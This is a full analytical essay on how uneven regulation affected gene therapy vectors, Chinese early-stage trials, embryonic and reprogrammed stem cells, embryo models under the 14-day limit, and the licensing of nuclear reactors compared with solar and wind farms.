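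Most of the slump would probably have happened even if the rules had not changed. It probably lasted longer because investors retreated, and regulators probably added a real delay mainly in blood stem cell trials. It is unclear how far the FDA's actions caused the investors' retreat, since a three-month halt may frighten shareholders for years. Kapoor and Klueter can't settle this, because they treat the halts as part of the setback.

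### Who gained

Two other vectors came into wider use. Adeno-associated virus (AAV) causes no known human disease, and the gene it delivers can keep working for years in cells that do not divide, but it can carry only a small gene. Lentiviruses, a group of retroviruses that includes HIV, insert their genes into chromosomes but can also enter cells that are not dividing. Researchers learned to build lentiviral vectors that are less likely to switch on neighbouring genes.

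Only 2% of the trials in the database by January 2004 used AAV, compared with about 10% of those added between then and the end of 2015. The retrovirus share fell from 28% to 13% between the two groups. *Viral vector‐based gene therapies in the clinic* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists seven viral gene therapies that the FDA had approved since 2021, five of which used AAV. Researchers switched to lentiviruses for much of the work with blood stem cells. A team at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis began treating SCID-X1 with a lentivirus in 2016, and none of its 18 infants had developed leukaemia when Scientific American reported on them about five years later.

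This resembles the insulin case in one respect, since the 2003 halt applied to retroviruses in blood stem cells but not to AAV. But uneven oversight probably had little to do with AAV's rise. Jude Samulski and a student had shown its main advantage by 1994, and laboratories were already asking for it before Gelsinger died. Wilson switched to AAV because it was safer. Lentiviruses are also retroviruses, so the halt should have held them back too, but they succeeded anyway.

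Adenoviruses were still the most common viral vector in the trials added after 2003, at about 20%. By 2021, however, researchers were using them mainly against cancer and in vaccines, including several for COVID-19. The immune response that adenoviruses provoke, which killed Gelsinger, is useful in a vaccine.

It is harder to show that rival treatments outside gene therapy gained. Enzyme replacement, which gives patients regular doses of the protein they lack, was already on the market for some inherited diseases in the early 1990s. In 1994, antibodies recovered from their own slump when American and European regulators approved the heart drug ReoPro. They became bestsellers mostly for diseases such as arthritis and cancer, where gene therapy had little to offer. Some of the money that left gene therapy may have gone into antibodies, but Kapoor and Klueter did not trace it.

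The race was closer in spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Nusinersen, a drug made of a short strand of modified genetic material, won FDA approval in December 2016, and the AAV therapy Zolgensma followed in 2019. The gap was under three years, so a slowdown in gene therapy of five to ten years could easily have changed the order. Zolgensma still found a market because its single infusion appealed to families facing repeated spinal injections of nusinersen.

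The delay may have done more harm in haemophilia. Katherine High's group first tried an AAV therapy in people around 2001, but the FDA approved no gene therapy for the disease until 2022. Meanwhile, patients could take clotting factor regularly, and since 2017 those with haemophilia A have also had an effective antibody, emicizumab. Pfizer won approval for Beqvez, its gene therapy for haemophilia B, in 2024 and dropped it early in 2025, citing limited interest from patients and doctors. The $3.5 million price probably also reduced demand. A gene therapy that arrived ten years sooner would have faced weaker competition, but nobody had a good enough vector in 2001.

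### Early approvals in China and Europe

China approved Gendicine for head and neck cancer in 2003, the same year as the FDA's halt. The drug is an adenovirus that carries p53, a gene that restrains tumours. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy until 2015. Clinical Trials Arena contrasts China's decision with the caution of American and European regulators, which seems fair, because the FDA never approved a very similar product from the American company Introgen. Lighter review is the most likely reason that China approved a gene therapy first.

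China gained little from that lead. Edelstein and colleagues list only three Chinese trials up to January 2004, and the figures in Hanna and colleagues imply about 57 by the end of 2015, compared with about 1,560 in the United States. The field had moved on to other vectors and to inherited diseases, where experience of injecting an adenovirus into tumours was of limited use, and nothing in the market locked in China's early lead.

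Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. It was an AAV therapy for a very rare disorder of fat metabolism. The European Medicines Agency approved it under "exceptional circumstances", a procedure that applies when a disease is too rare for a company to collect complete evidence and that requires a review of the data each year. (Japan later went further, conditionally approving cell therapies that had yet to prove their benefit.) Glybera cost about €1.1 million per patient. The French health authority declined to recommend it, its German counterpart could not quantify the benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2017 after hardly any sales.

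Hanna and colleagues suggest that the approval nevertheless revived investors' enthusiasm, citing the 521 trials that began between 2012 and 2015. The approval may have helped, but better AAV vectors and good results in animals had already brought researchers back to human trials by about 2010.

### How early trials moved to China

China's current strength comes from the rules for starting a trial. By March 2023 the database listed 651 Chinese trials and 2,054 American ones, according to AJMC (2024), an American medical journal. Compared with the earlier totals, China had added roughly 590 trials since 2015 and the United States roughly 490. Some of the Chinese increase may reflect better records, since Edelstein and colleagues had struggled to get information from Asian regulators.

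Many of these studies are *investigator-initiated trials*, which are formally run by a hospital doctor, though a company may supply the treatment. The hospital's own scientific and ethics committees review the plan, and the hospital registers the study with the health authorities. Haseltine explains in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* that the National Medical Products Administration, China's equivalent of the FDA, does not directly oversee these trials. The pathway was meant for experienced doctors whose patients had no other options, but Haseltine writes that it has become the usual route for early company-backed trials that would face longer review elsewhere.

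In the United States a company must apply to the FDA before it treats anyone. The agency then has only 30 days to object, but most of the burden comes earlier, in the animal studies and manufacturing records the application must contain.

CAR-T therapy shows what a difference in oversight can do. In the standard version, technicians take T cells (a type of immune cell) from a cancer patient, add a gene for a receptor that recognises the cancer, grow the cells and return them to the patient. Regulators around the world have approved more than ten such products. They work well against several blood cancers, but a factory has to make a separate batch for each patient. A newer approach is to inject a vector that adds the gene to T cells inside the body. Doctors could then give every patient the same product, without waiting for a batch to be made.

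EsoBiotec, a small Belgian company, reported the first clinical data on this method from an investigator-initiated trial in China. The patients had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and the first full report covered only four of them. That was enough to interest AstraZeneca, which agreed in March 2025 to buy EsoBiotec for up to $1 billion.

This is a clear case of relocation, since the company had no need to be in China except for the trial. It is less certain that lighter review alone decided who was first. The FDA official Vijay Kumar lists lower costs and faster enrolment among the main reasons companies run early trials abroad, and those advantages would remain if the rules were identical. Still, Interius, an American competitor, began its first human trial in Australia, where a hospital ethics committee can also clear most early studies without a full review by the national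 regulator. Two companies from different countries chose places with light review for the same kind of product, which suggests that the rules had some influence.

The milestone here is early data from a few patients, and regulators have not yet approved any CAR-T therapy made inside the body. If the method succeeds, another company may bring it to market before the one that first demonstrated it.

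China changed its rules for investigator-initiated trials on 1 May 2026. Haseltine reports that these trials must now take place in top-tier hospitals, after preclinical safety studies and formal ethics approval. The rules also let hospitals charge patients for experimental therapies, so a hospital can earn money from a trial that its own committees approve. BioCentury's *New rules add rigor while fueling China’s gene and cell therapy engine* (2026) predicts that the sector will speed up, because the new framework keeps timelines short and adds a strong incentive to offer new treatments.

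### A death in Shanghai

Families had paid for experimental treatment before the new rules. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a mutation that affected her brain development received a gene-editing treatment at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. She died days later of a severe immune reaction. The public learned of her death only in July 2026, from an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch (summarised in *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire*, The Straits Times, 2026). Her parents had paid more than $800,000 and had reportedly not been told the full risks, according to *Chinese university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial* (The Straits Times, 2026).

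In November 2026 the Chinese authorities fired two researchers and disciplined several others after a child died in a gene-editing trial. Investigators found that the scientists had not flagged warning signs from a safety study in monkeys and had left the death out of their published paper (The Straits Times, *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, 2026). Haseltine counts a second undisclosed death in the same type of trial.

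Like Gelsinger's case, this one involved an immune reaction, warning signs in monkeys and poor consent. The main difference was in what followed. The FDA suspended the Penn trials four months after Gelsinger died, whereas the Shanghai death stayed out of public view for some 16 months, during which other teams could not learn from it. The new Chinese rule on safety studies would not necessarily have saved the girl, because a monkey study had already been done but needed someone independent to review it.

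Close oversight does not prevent deaths either. Three patients who could no longer walk died after receiving Elevidys, an AAV therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA had approved in 2023 under its accelerated programme. In July 2025 the FDA asked the manufacturer to pause all use, but it soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk. High doses of AAV have also killed patients in trials for another muscle disease. AAV is considered the safe vector partly because people compare it with earlier vectors.

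The Elevidys pause was much narrower than the 2003 halt. It covered one product and, after a few weeks, only one group of patients. Regulators now know more about why particular vectors cause harm, so they have less need to stop a whole class of trials.

### The American replies

The United States has responded to China's speed partly by offering an easier route to approval. The FDA's *plausible mechanism framework* is for diseases too rare for an ordinary trial. A developer has to identify the genetic fault behind the disease, then show that the treatment corrects it in patients and that they do better than the known course of the disease would predict. Success in a few consecutive patients can support approval. Cherqui (2026), in *Small populations, big impact*, expects that the framework may shorten development.

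It was modeled on the treatment of a baby known as KJ, who had a dangerous liver enzyme deficiency. In 2025, within nine months of the diagnosis, doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ with a gene-editing therapy designed for KJ alone. Cherqui compares this with the six or more years that a gene therapy usually takes to reach the clinic. The treatment was the first of its kind anywhere, and the FDA permitted it, so a country with a demanding regulator can still be the first to treat a patient.

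The framework eases the end of development, so it does little about China's advantage, which is that investigator-initiated trials make the beginning faster. A CAR-T therapy for myeloma also might not qualify, since the disease is fairly common and has no single genetic cause to correct.

The FDA has also responded by warning that starting trials abroad might prove "counterproductive". Kumar, the acting head of the office that reviews cell and gene therapies, said this at a meeting in May 2026, according to Pink Sheet's *First-In-China Trials May Be ‘Counterproductive’ For Sponsors, US FDA CBER Official Says*. He doubted whether foreign trials would always meet American standards for manufacturing, animal safety data and consent, and whether their results would apply to American patients. He also warned that companies would miss the agency's new fast programmes, and that American hospitals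 without early experience of a treatment might be slower to start the large final trials.

If Kumar is right, a company that relocates reaches the first milestone sooner but loses some of that lead before approval. He offered no figures, and his agency has an interest in keeping trials at home. Companies that have paid for both kinds of trial continue to go to China, which suggests that they expect a net benefit.

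Haseltine reports that American officials are considering adopting elements of the Chinese pathway. However, in April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved language that would forbid the FDA to accept clinical data from China in support of an application to begin American trials. The ban would take effect one year after the bill became law. A company in EsoBiotec's position could still get its first results in a Chinese hospital, but it would need other evidence before it could treat an American patient.

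## Embryo research limits, reprogrammed stem cells and embryo models

Officials wrote the rules on insulin genes and gene therapy to prevent physical harm, so they could relax them as evidence of safety came in. Limits on embryo research rest mainly on a moral objection to destroying human embryos, which evidence of safety doesn't address. A method that needs no new embryos can avoid that objection. Scientists developed two such methods while embryo research was restricted: reprogrammed stem cells, which come from ordinary adult tissue, and embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that imitate an embryo. The restrictions may not have caused either development.

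### The limits on federal money

An *embryonic stem cell* comes from an embryo about five days old. It can keep multiplying and become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so doctors hoped to grow replacement nerve, heart or pancreas cells from it. James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin first isolated these cells from human embryos in 1998. He used embryos left over from fertility treatment, and removing the cells destroyed the embryos. The cells from one embryo can start a *line*, a culture that supplies many laboratories for years.

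Thomson had funding from Geron, a biotechnology company. Since the mid-1990s the *Dickey-Wicker amendment* has barred federal funding of research that creates or destroys human embryos. In 1999 a government lawyer concluded that the amendment did not cover research on stem cell lines that others had derived, because the cells are not embryos. NIH invited grant applications in August 2000, but the incoming Bush administration put the applications on hold.

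On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise under which federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying newer ones. The policy left private, state and local funding unrestricted and allowed the first federal grants for research on these cells. It was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had come to expect under President Clinton.

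The conditions on federal funding burdened researchers. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that mouse cells had contaminated most of the eligible lines, which made them poorly suited to therapy. A scientist who used newer lines with private money and older ones with a federal grant had to run two physically separate laboratories.

### How far American research fell behind

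To measure the policy's effect, Furman and colleagues counted how many American and foreign papers cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. That field also began growing rapidly in 1998 and interested biologists about as much, but it faced no new funding rule. They used its balance of American and foreign papers to estimate what would have happened to embryonic stem cell research without the policy.

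American output was 35–40% below the expected level. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003, then shrank to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors two years later. American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but were unaffected after that. State governments also helped, but their first grants went out in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

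The policy does not easily explain the timing of the fall. American output was already 51% below expectation in 2001, yet Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so few papers published that year can have responded to an announcement made in August. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists, and they accept that this uncertainty may have mattered more than the policy. But the election was not settled until December 2000, which left little time for the uncertainty to affect output in 2001.

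The result also depends on the comparison group. When the comparison is with papers on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall is clear only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could easily have moved from human embryonic cells into those neighbouring fields. But such a move would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the shortfall look larger. It seems more likely that the United States was falling behind in stem cell research generally, or that the dispute over embryos discouraged work on all kinds of stem cell. Either way, this comparison gives little sign that many American scientists switched to other stem cells.

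Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead found no significant aggregate effect. They counted publications up to 2010 and compared each country group's share of embryonic stem cell papers with its share of papers in other fields.

| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
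| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams treat the early years. Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells by 2010, only 42 of which appeared in the five years after Thomson's paper, so even a severe shortfall in those years would barely change the total. Furman and colleagues estimated the early and late years separately. The teams also counted different papers. Furman and colleagues included only papers that cited the early work, so they would have missed research that started from something new. Vakili and colleagues included any paper about the cells, but they had almost no publications from before the policy to use as a baseline.

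The two studies' findings are more similar than their headlines imply. Vakili and colleagues also report an early lag, and both studies describe a recovery. Together they suggest a delay of perhaps three years at the start of a field that would need decades to produce a treatment.

The recovery changed where the work took place. In 2007 American states provided about $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research, nearly three times what NIH spent on it in the 2008 fiscal year. California alone accounted for 30% of American publications. Nearly 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author, and these co-authors came disproportionately from countries with flexible rules. So the federal limit led other public funders to spend more, a response the simple race model leaves out.

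Countries with restrictive rules did much worse. Germany and Japan each produced 4% of embryonic stem cell papers, about half their share of papers on other stem cells. These countries typically made at least some of the work a crime, so scientists couldn't get around the rules by finding a donor. The laws may not explain the whole gap, because some countries with flexible rules, such as Singapore, were also investing heavily in the field.

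In the United States, the lasting damage was probably to derivation, the making of new stem cell lines, which the 2001 policy excluded from federal funding. A study by Moon and Cho, discussed by Vakili and colleagues, found that American scientists lost ground in derivation relative to the rest of their embryonic stem cell work. But derivation accounted for less than a tenth of publications, and researchers could often relocate it or do it with foreign partners.

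### Whether the limits led to reprogrammed cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi at Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into cells that behaved like embryonic stem cells. They used viruses to insert 24 genes that seemed important in these cells, then removed genes one at a time and found that four were enough. The resulting cells are called *induced pluripotent stem cells*, or iPS cells, where "pluripotent" means able to become any cell type in the body. In 2007 Yamanaka's laboratory and Thomson's separately reported human versions.

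It is not clear that limits on embryo research pushed scientists to find a way round them. A Japanese laboratory made the discovery with Japanese funding, so the American limits could have contributed only indirectly. Japan had strict rules of its own, and Vakili and colleagues class it among the restrictive countries. But the breakthrough came in mouse cells, and neither country's limits applied to mouse embryos.

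Yamanaka had a moral motive for pursuing reprogramming. He told the *New York Times* in 2007 that looking at a human embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic had made him want an alternative to using embryos. A scientist could have felt the same under any rules. Reprogramming also had a practical advantage, because cells made from a patient's own tissue should be less likely to provoke rejection.

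Embryonic stem cell research also made the discovery of iPS cells possible. The review *iPSCs* explains that Yamanaka's group drew the candidate genes it tested from studies of genes active in embryonic cells. A ban wide enough to stop those studies would have delayed iPS cells too. The limits may have increased demand for iPS cells, but there is no good evidence that they caused the invention.

The case is stronger that limits on embryo research sped up the adoption of iPS cells. *Democracy Derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) found that scientists took up iPS cells much faster than they had taken up embryonic stem cells. Researchers who used only iPS cells hardly mentioned worries about funding, and none brought up policy restrictions. But iPS cells were fairly easy to make, and laboratories could grow them with methods that embryonic stem cell researchers had spent a decade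 developing, so they would have spread faster even under equal rules.

### Used side by side

Scott and colleagues found that laboratories kept using embryonic cells in the first few years after iPS cells became available, which they would not have done if iPS cells had been a straightforward substitute. In 2008, 15 papers used iPS cells, and three of those also used embryonic cells. By 2010, 161 papers used iPS cells, and 100 of them used both. Among senior scientists who published with iPS cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 worked with both types and 14 with iPS cells alone.

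The main reason was that embryonic cells were the standard of comparison. A laboratory claiming to have made equivalent cells had to show that they behaved like embryonic ones. Scott and colleagues concluded that cutting funds for embryonic cell research would also harm iPS research, though they acknowledged that scientists might only be testing the new cells before switching to them.

Later spending trends lend some support to the vetting explanation. NIH (2026) reports that its spending on embryonic stem cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while spending on iPS cells has risen steadily. This shift came long after President Obama lifted the 2001 restrictions in March 2009, so heavier limits on embryonic cells can't fully explain it.

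The 2001 policy may have had a more lasting effect on which embryonic lines scientists use. Three of Thomson's original lines, H1, H7 and H9, were eligible for federal money throughout. When Scott and colleagues asked researchers at a conference in 2010 why they had chosen their cells, 25 of the 38 embryonic stem cell researchers who talked about usefulness named one of the three. Owen-Smith notes in *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* that even after the policy changed, newly eligible lines had yet to appear in significant numbers. This resembles lock-in, because a reference line becomes more useful as more laboratories publish results with it. The policy probably strengthened these lines' lead, but as the first ever made, they would have had an advantage anyway.

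### Who reached patients first

Embryonic stem cells reached a patient first, but iPS cells won the first approval.

| Milestone | Embryonic stem cells | iPS cells |
|---|---|---|
| First human cells | 1998 | 2007 |
| First patient | 2010 | 2014 |
| First approval | Still in late trials in spring 2026 | March 2026, conditional |

In October 2010, Geron treated the first patient with cells derived from embryonic stem cells, in an American trial for spinal cord injury. In 2014, a team led by the Japanese research institute RIKEN transplanted retinal cells grown from iPS cells. The 2001 limits evidently did not stop an American company from being first to treat a patient, although they may have delayed it.

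On 6 March 2026 Japan became the first country to approve treatments made from iPS cells. JST's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026) describes the trial evidence for the two products. ReHeart, from the Osaka University spin-off Cuorips, is a thin sheet of heart muscle cells that surgeons attach to a failing heart. All eight patients in the trial had fewer symptoms and better heart function. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, consists of immature nerve cells that surgeons inject into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, who lack the chemical messenger dopamine. Seven patients received the cells, which produced dopamine in all six whose response doctors could evaluate.

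Neither trial had a randomised control group, which matters particularly in Parkinson's disease because patients often improve after a sham operation. In the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026), the regulator said it expected Amchepry to have "some efficacy" and acceptable safety, but noted that the available information was limited.

Japan could approve the products on this basis because it has a special approval route for *regenerative medicine*, the repair of the body with living cells or tissue. Officials may approve such a product for a limited period once its safety is established and its benefit can reasonably be assumed. The company then sells it while collecting better evidence. Both approvals last seven years, and the planned follow-up covers 75 patients for ReHeart and 35 for Amchepry, according to The Nation's *Japan OKs World's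 1st iPS Cell-Based Products*.

Critics have long objected to this arrangement. When Scientific American (2018) covered an earlier stage of the heart-sheet project, the project's leader, the surgeon Yoshiki Sawa, agreed that a control group was important for proving efficacy but pointed out that Japan did not require one before sale. BioNews reported that after the 2026 approvals, the surgeon Hiroshi Kawaguchi called the evidence "very limited". There is some reason for caution, because two earlier products approved through this route, a sheet of thigh-muscle cells for heart failure and a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries, left the Japanese market in 2024 after follow-up failed to confirm enough benefit.

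### The cells or the approval route

Parkinson's disease offers an unusually close comparison between the two cell types. In April 2025 *Nature* published the trial behind Amchepry alongside an American and Canadian trial of bemdaneprocel, a similar product made from embryonic stem cells. Twelve patients had received the embryonic product and seven the iPS product. Both products appeared safe, and both trials reported signs that the cells had survived and that some patients' movement had improved.

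Sumitomo then applied for approval in Japan in August 2025, with its seven-patient trial as the main evidence. BlueRock Therapeutics, the developer of bemdaneprocel, instead began a larger trial with about 100 patients, some of whom receive sham surgery. On the published evidence, bemdaneprocel, the embryonic product, would have had about as good a case under the Japanese rules. If both companies had faced the American standard, neither would have had approval in March 2026. Japan's lead at this milestone is therefore due mostly to its approval route and little to the source of the cells.

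The main technical advantage of iPS cells, that doctors can in principle make them from each patient's own tissue, played no part either. Amchepry comes from a single healthy donor because a separate batch for every patient would be slow and expensive. The donor has the most common Japanese tissue type, which matches only about 17% of the population, and patients take an immune-suppressing drug for about a year. In this respect the product is much like one made from an embryonic line.

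But the cell source and the approval route are not entirely separate. The Medicine Maker closely links Japan's push to speed up regenerative medicine to Yamanaka's discovery. Japan spent heavily on iPS cells and restricted embryonic ones, so a Japanese company using the fast route was more likely to do so with an iPS product. Japan's rules favoured iPS cells in both research and approval, although the approval route is open to other cell therapies.

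The value of this lead is also uncertain. Shimomura (2026) reports in *Sumitomo to Launch Post-Marketing Study for iPSC Therapy by Year-End* that Sumitomo's follow-up study was due to begin only by the end of 2026. If the milestone is proof of benefit in a controlled trial, a product made from embryonic stem cells could still reach it first. The company Vertex reported in 2025 that 10 of 12 patients with type 1 diabetes who were given a full dose of insulin-making cells derived from embryonic stem cells no longer needed insulin injections after a year.

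### The American pause of 2026

On 23 January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, the list of lines that federally funded scientists may use. It also asked for public comment on whether iPS cells and other methods could replace embryonic stem cells. Its main reasons were that laboratories were submitting fewer lines and that the alternatives had improved. In NIH (2026), health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke of moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete".

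The pause's immediate burden is small. The 503 lines already on the list remain eligible, and NIH had not added one since December 2023. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which represents almost 5,000 scientists and others in the field, still asked NIH to lift the pause. BioNews' *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reports the society's arguments that iPS cells can't fully replace embryonic ones and that future lines could fill gaps. The society also argued that new restrictions would not save any embryos, because federal money already can't pay for deriving lines. When comments closed on 24 April, the pause was still in force, and its only firm result was that no new lines could join the list.

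The pause matters more as an example of how progress on an alternative technology can affect oversight. In 2001 opponents of embryo research had no equivalent cell to propose instead. Once iPS cells existed, officials could present a restriction as modernisation. When an alternative advances under uneven oversight, people can then use its progress to argue for making oversight more uneven, even if scientists still need the original for comparison.

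### The 14-day limit

A different rule limits how long researchers may grow a human embryo outside the body. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a maximum of 14 days. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines. At about 14 days the *primitive streak* appears, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. An embryo rarely splits into twins after this, so the committee treated the streak's appearance as the point when an individual begins to develop.

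For about three decades the limit had almost no practical effect, because nobody could keep human embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, led by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge, grew embryos to day 12 or 13, then stopped the experiments to stay within the limit. No American federal law required Brivanlou's team to stop, and its decision resembles the voluntary compliance that Cook-Deegan found in the gene-splicing moratorium.

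Without the 14-day limit, someone would probably have grown a human embryo past that point by about 2020. In 2019 two teams in China grew monkey embryos to about day 20, past the appearance of the primitive streak. Human embryos might not have done as well with the methods of 2016, because those grown that way flattened against the dish and lost much of their normal shape.

### Models that went further

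Stem cells can partly organise themselves if researchers put them together under the right conditions. In 2014 Brivanlou's laboratory confined human embryonic stem cells to tiny discs, where they formed rings corresponding to the body's basic tissue layers. A real embryo forms these layers when the primitive streak appears.

In 2020 Naomi Moris, Alfonso Martinez Arias and colleagues at Cambridge made three-dimensional embryo models, called *gastruloids*, from human embryonic stem cells. Within about three days the gastruloids had lengthened and showed patterns of gene activity resembling an embryo's at around 18 to 21 days. They had no brain region and none of the tissue that forms the placenta, so they could not have become a fetus.

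In 2021 two teams reported more complete models called *blastoids*, which resemble an embryo at about five days, before it implants in the womb. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made a model with both the embryo's own tissue and its main supporting tissues, and grew it to a stage resembling day 14. Only a small share of the cell clusters developed properly.

Many of these models fell outside the rules for embryos, much as the chemically built insulin gene had fallen outside the rules for human DNA. British law was written for embryos that come from an egg, whether by fertilisation or cloning, and the models don't come from an egg. A limit counted in days would not have worked for gastruloids either. They start from cells already several days into development and skip some of the stages in between, so they can resemble a three-week embryo after three days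 in a dish.

The 14-day limit very probably decided which method first showed human development beyond that stage. It stopped embryo research at a fixed point, so any model that got past that point would be first. The monkey results suggest that embryo research was close behind, or even ahead, when the gastruloids appeared, so under equal rules the order could easily have been different.

It is much less clear that the limit caused scientists to develop the models. Researchers made the first blastoids from mouse cells in 2018, and by 2022 they had mouse models with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain, even though mouse embryos are plentiful and no 14-day rule covers them. A laboratory can produce models in large numbers, change their genes and study the results, without asking fertility patients to donate embryos. These advantages would have led researchers to make human models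 even without the limit, though the limit probably added to the models' appeal.

Like iPS cells, embryo models still depend on the material they stand in for. Scientists can use a gastruloid to study how three-week tissue might develop, but they have to check it against a real embryo of that age. Very few are available, mainly from historical collections and rare donations after abortion. The limit on embryo research therefore gave models the lead beyond day 14 but also made it harder to tell how accurate they are.

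### New rules for the models

Australia was the first country to bring a human embryo model clearly within its embryo law. The law's definition of an embryo includes entities made by processes other than fertilisation if they have the potential to develop as far as the primitive streak. José Polo's laboratory at Monash University in Melbourne had made one of the two types of blastoid reported in 2021, using reprogrammed skin cells. The national licensing committee decided that Polo's blastoids met the definition, so further work with them needed the same kind of licence as work with an embryo.

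Other countries relied mostly on guidelines. The ISSCR, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, revised them in 2021. It asked for specialised review of models of both the embryo and its supporting tissues, and lighter oversight of simpler ones such as gastruloids. It also stopped prohibiting the growth of real embryos beyond 14 days and proposed case-by-case review after public discussion. The revision did not change national laws, so the 14-day limit remained in countries such as Britain.

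Simple models soon became more complete, which made the two categories hard to separate. In 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction and recommended oversight of all three-dimensional embryo models, with a scientific justification and a defined endpoint for each experiment. It also ruled out putting a human model into a womb or growing one to the point where it might survive. A voluntary British code of practice from 2024 takes a similar approach. It sets no single time limit but calls for researchers to justify how long each experiment will run.

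The lighter treatment of embryo models is easiest to defend if they can't become a baby, and the evidence so far suggests they can't. In 2023 a Chinese team put monkey blastoids into female monkeys. A few of the monkeys showed early signs of pregnancy, but none produced a fetus. The defence weakens as the models improve, because the features that make them scientifically useful are largely the ones that make them resemble embryos.

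Some advisers would reduce the difference by loosening the older rule. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit for embryos and a corresponding limit for embryo models. The British fertility regulator backed a 28-day limit for embryos in November 2024, though only Parliament can change the law. The longer limit would let scientists study embryos for two more weeks of development and check models against real embryos of the same stage.

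## Nuclear power and renewables: licensing, cost and the reversal of 2025

Nuclear power had a long head start on solar and wind. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, around the time engineers first fitted solar cells to satellites. Yet in the first half of 2026, solar and wind together produced 28% more American electricity than nuclear plants, according to federal data reported in Electrek's *Renewables’ installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year*. Many supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for the loss of its lead.

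The milestone in this case is large-scale use. The case also offers a rare test, because in 2025 the American government reversed its policy and began easing the review of reactors and tightening the review of solar and wind.

### What a reactor needs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every American commercial reactor, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before 1975. Under the Part 50 rules, which date from 1956, a company needs two approvals. A construction permit lets it start building from a preliminary design, and an operating licence lets it run the finished plant. The second decision comes after the company has spent most of the money. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never sold power commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation plans.

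In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which moves the main decisions ahead of construction. A company applies for one combined licence to build and operate a plant. It can use a reactor design that the NRC has already certified, which shortens the review. In return, it has to settle most of the design early and needs a licence amendment to change important parts later.

Either way, the applicant has to show how the plant would behave in a range of accidents, how it would affect the environment, and how the owner would guard it and handle an emergency. An independent committee of safety experts also reviews the application, and the NRC holds a hearing.

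The NRC bills applicants for its time. Reviewing combined licences for eight sites took its staff an average of 89,261 hours per site and required another $5 million for contractors, according to NRC figures. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the total comes to about $33 million per site. Certifying a design took about twice as many hours. Preparing an application can cost far more than the review. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its design for certification, though it would have had to do some of the engineering anyway. The contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research centre, counts licensing among the slowest and most expensive steps in developing a new reactor.

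Delay can cost a company more than the licensing fees. If it has already spent $5 billion on a plant and pays 7% interest on that money, each year of waiting costs $350 million, about ten times the average bill for a combined licence.

### What a solar or wind farm needs

No federal agency licenses solar panels or wind turbines the way the NRC licenses reactors. Developers mostly need permission to use the site, usually from a state or local government. Brookings' *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition* notes that very few wind and solar projects need any of the three main federal permits. Niskanen Center's *Streamlining permitting* reports that under 5% of onshore projects have needed a major federal review.

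| Approval | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Reactor: construction permit | 36 months |
| Reactor: combined licence, certified design | 30 months |
| Reactor: combined licence, uncertified design | 36–42 months |
| Solar or wind: state permit | mostly within about a year |
| Solar: full federal environmental study | about 2.5 years |

The reactor times are the standard periods the NRC planned for before the recent reforms. The state figure comes from pv magazine USA's *Most state-permitted U.S. solar and wind projects in 19 states* (2026), which reports that 90% of the applications that reached a decision were approved. The last figure is an average for 28 solar projects in Resources' *Speeding up solar projects siting review under the National Environmental Policy Act*. Those projects made up less than a tenth of the large solar farms that opened between 2009 and 2021, because most such farms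 are on state or private land and don't need the federal study.

Approval rates make local review look easier than it is, because they leave out developers who gave up. In a 2023 survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, developers said about a third of their siting applications over the previous five years had been cancelled. They named local ordinances, grid connection and community opposition as the leading causes. The Niskanen Center counts 395 restrictive local ordinances in 41 states. It also reports waits of more than four years for a grid connection, though new reactors need one too.

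Nuclear power therefore had a much heavier burden than renewables, at least until 2025. Much of the difference is easy to justify, since a serious reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate, a risk that solar panels don't pose.

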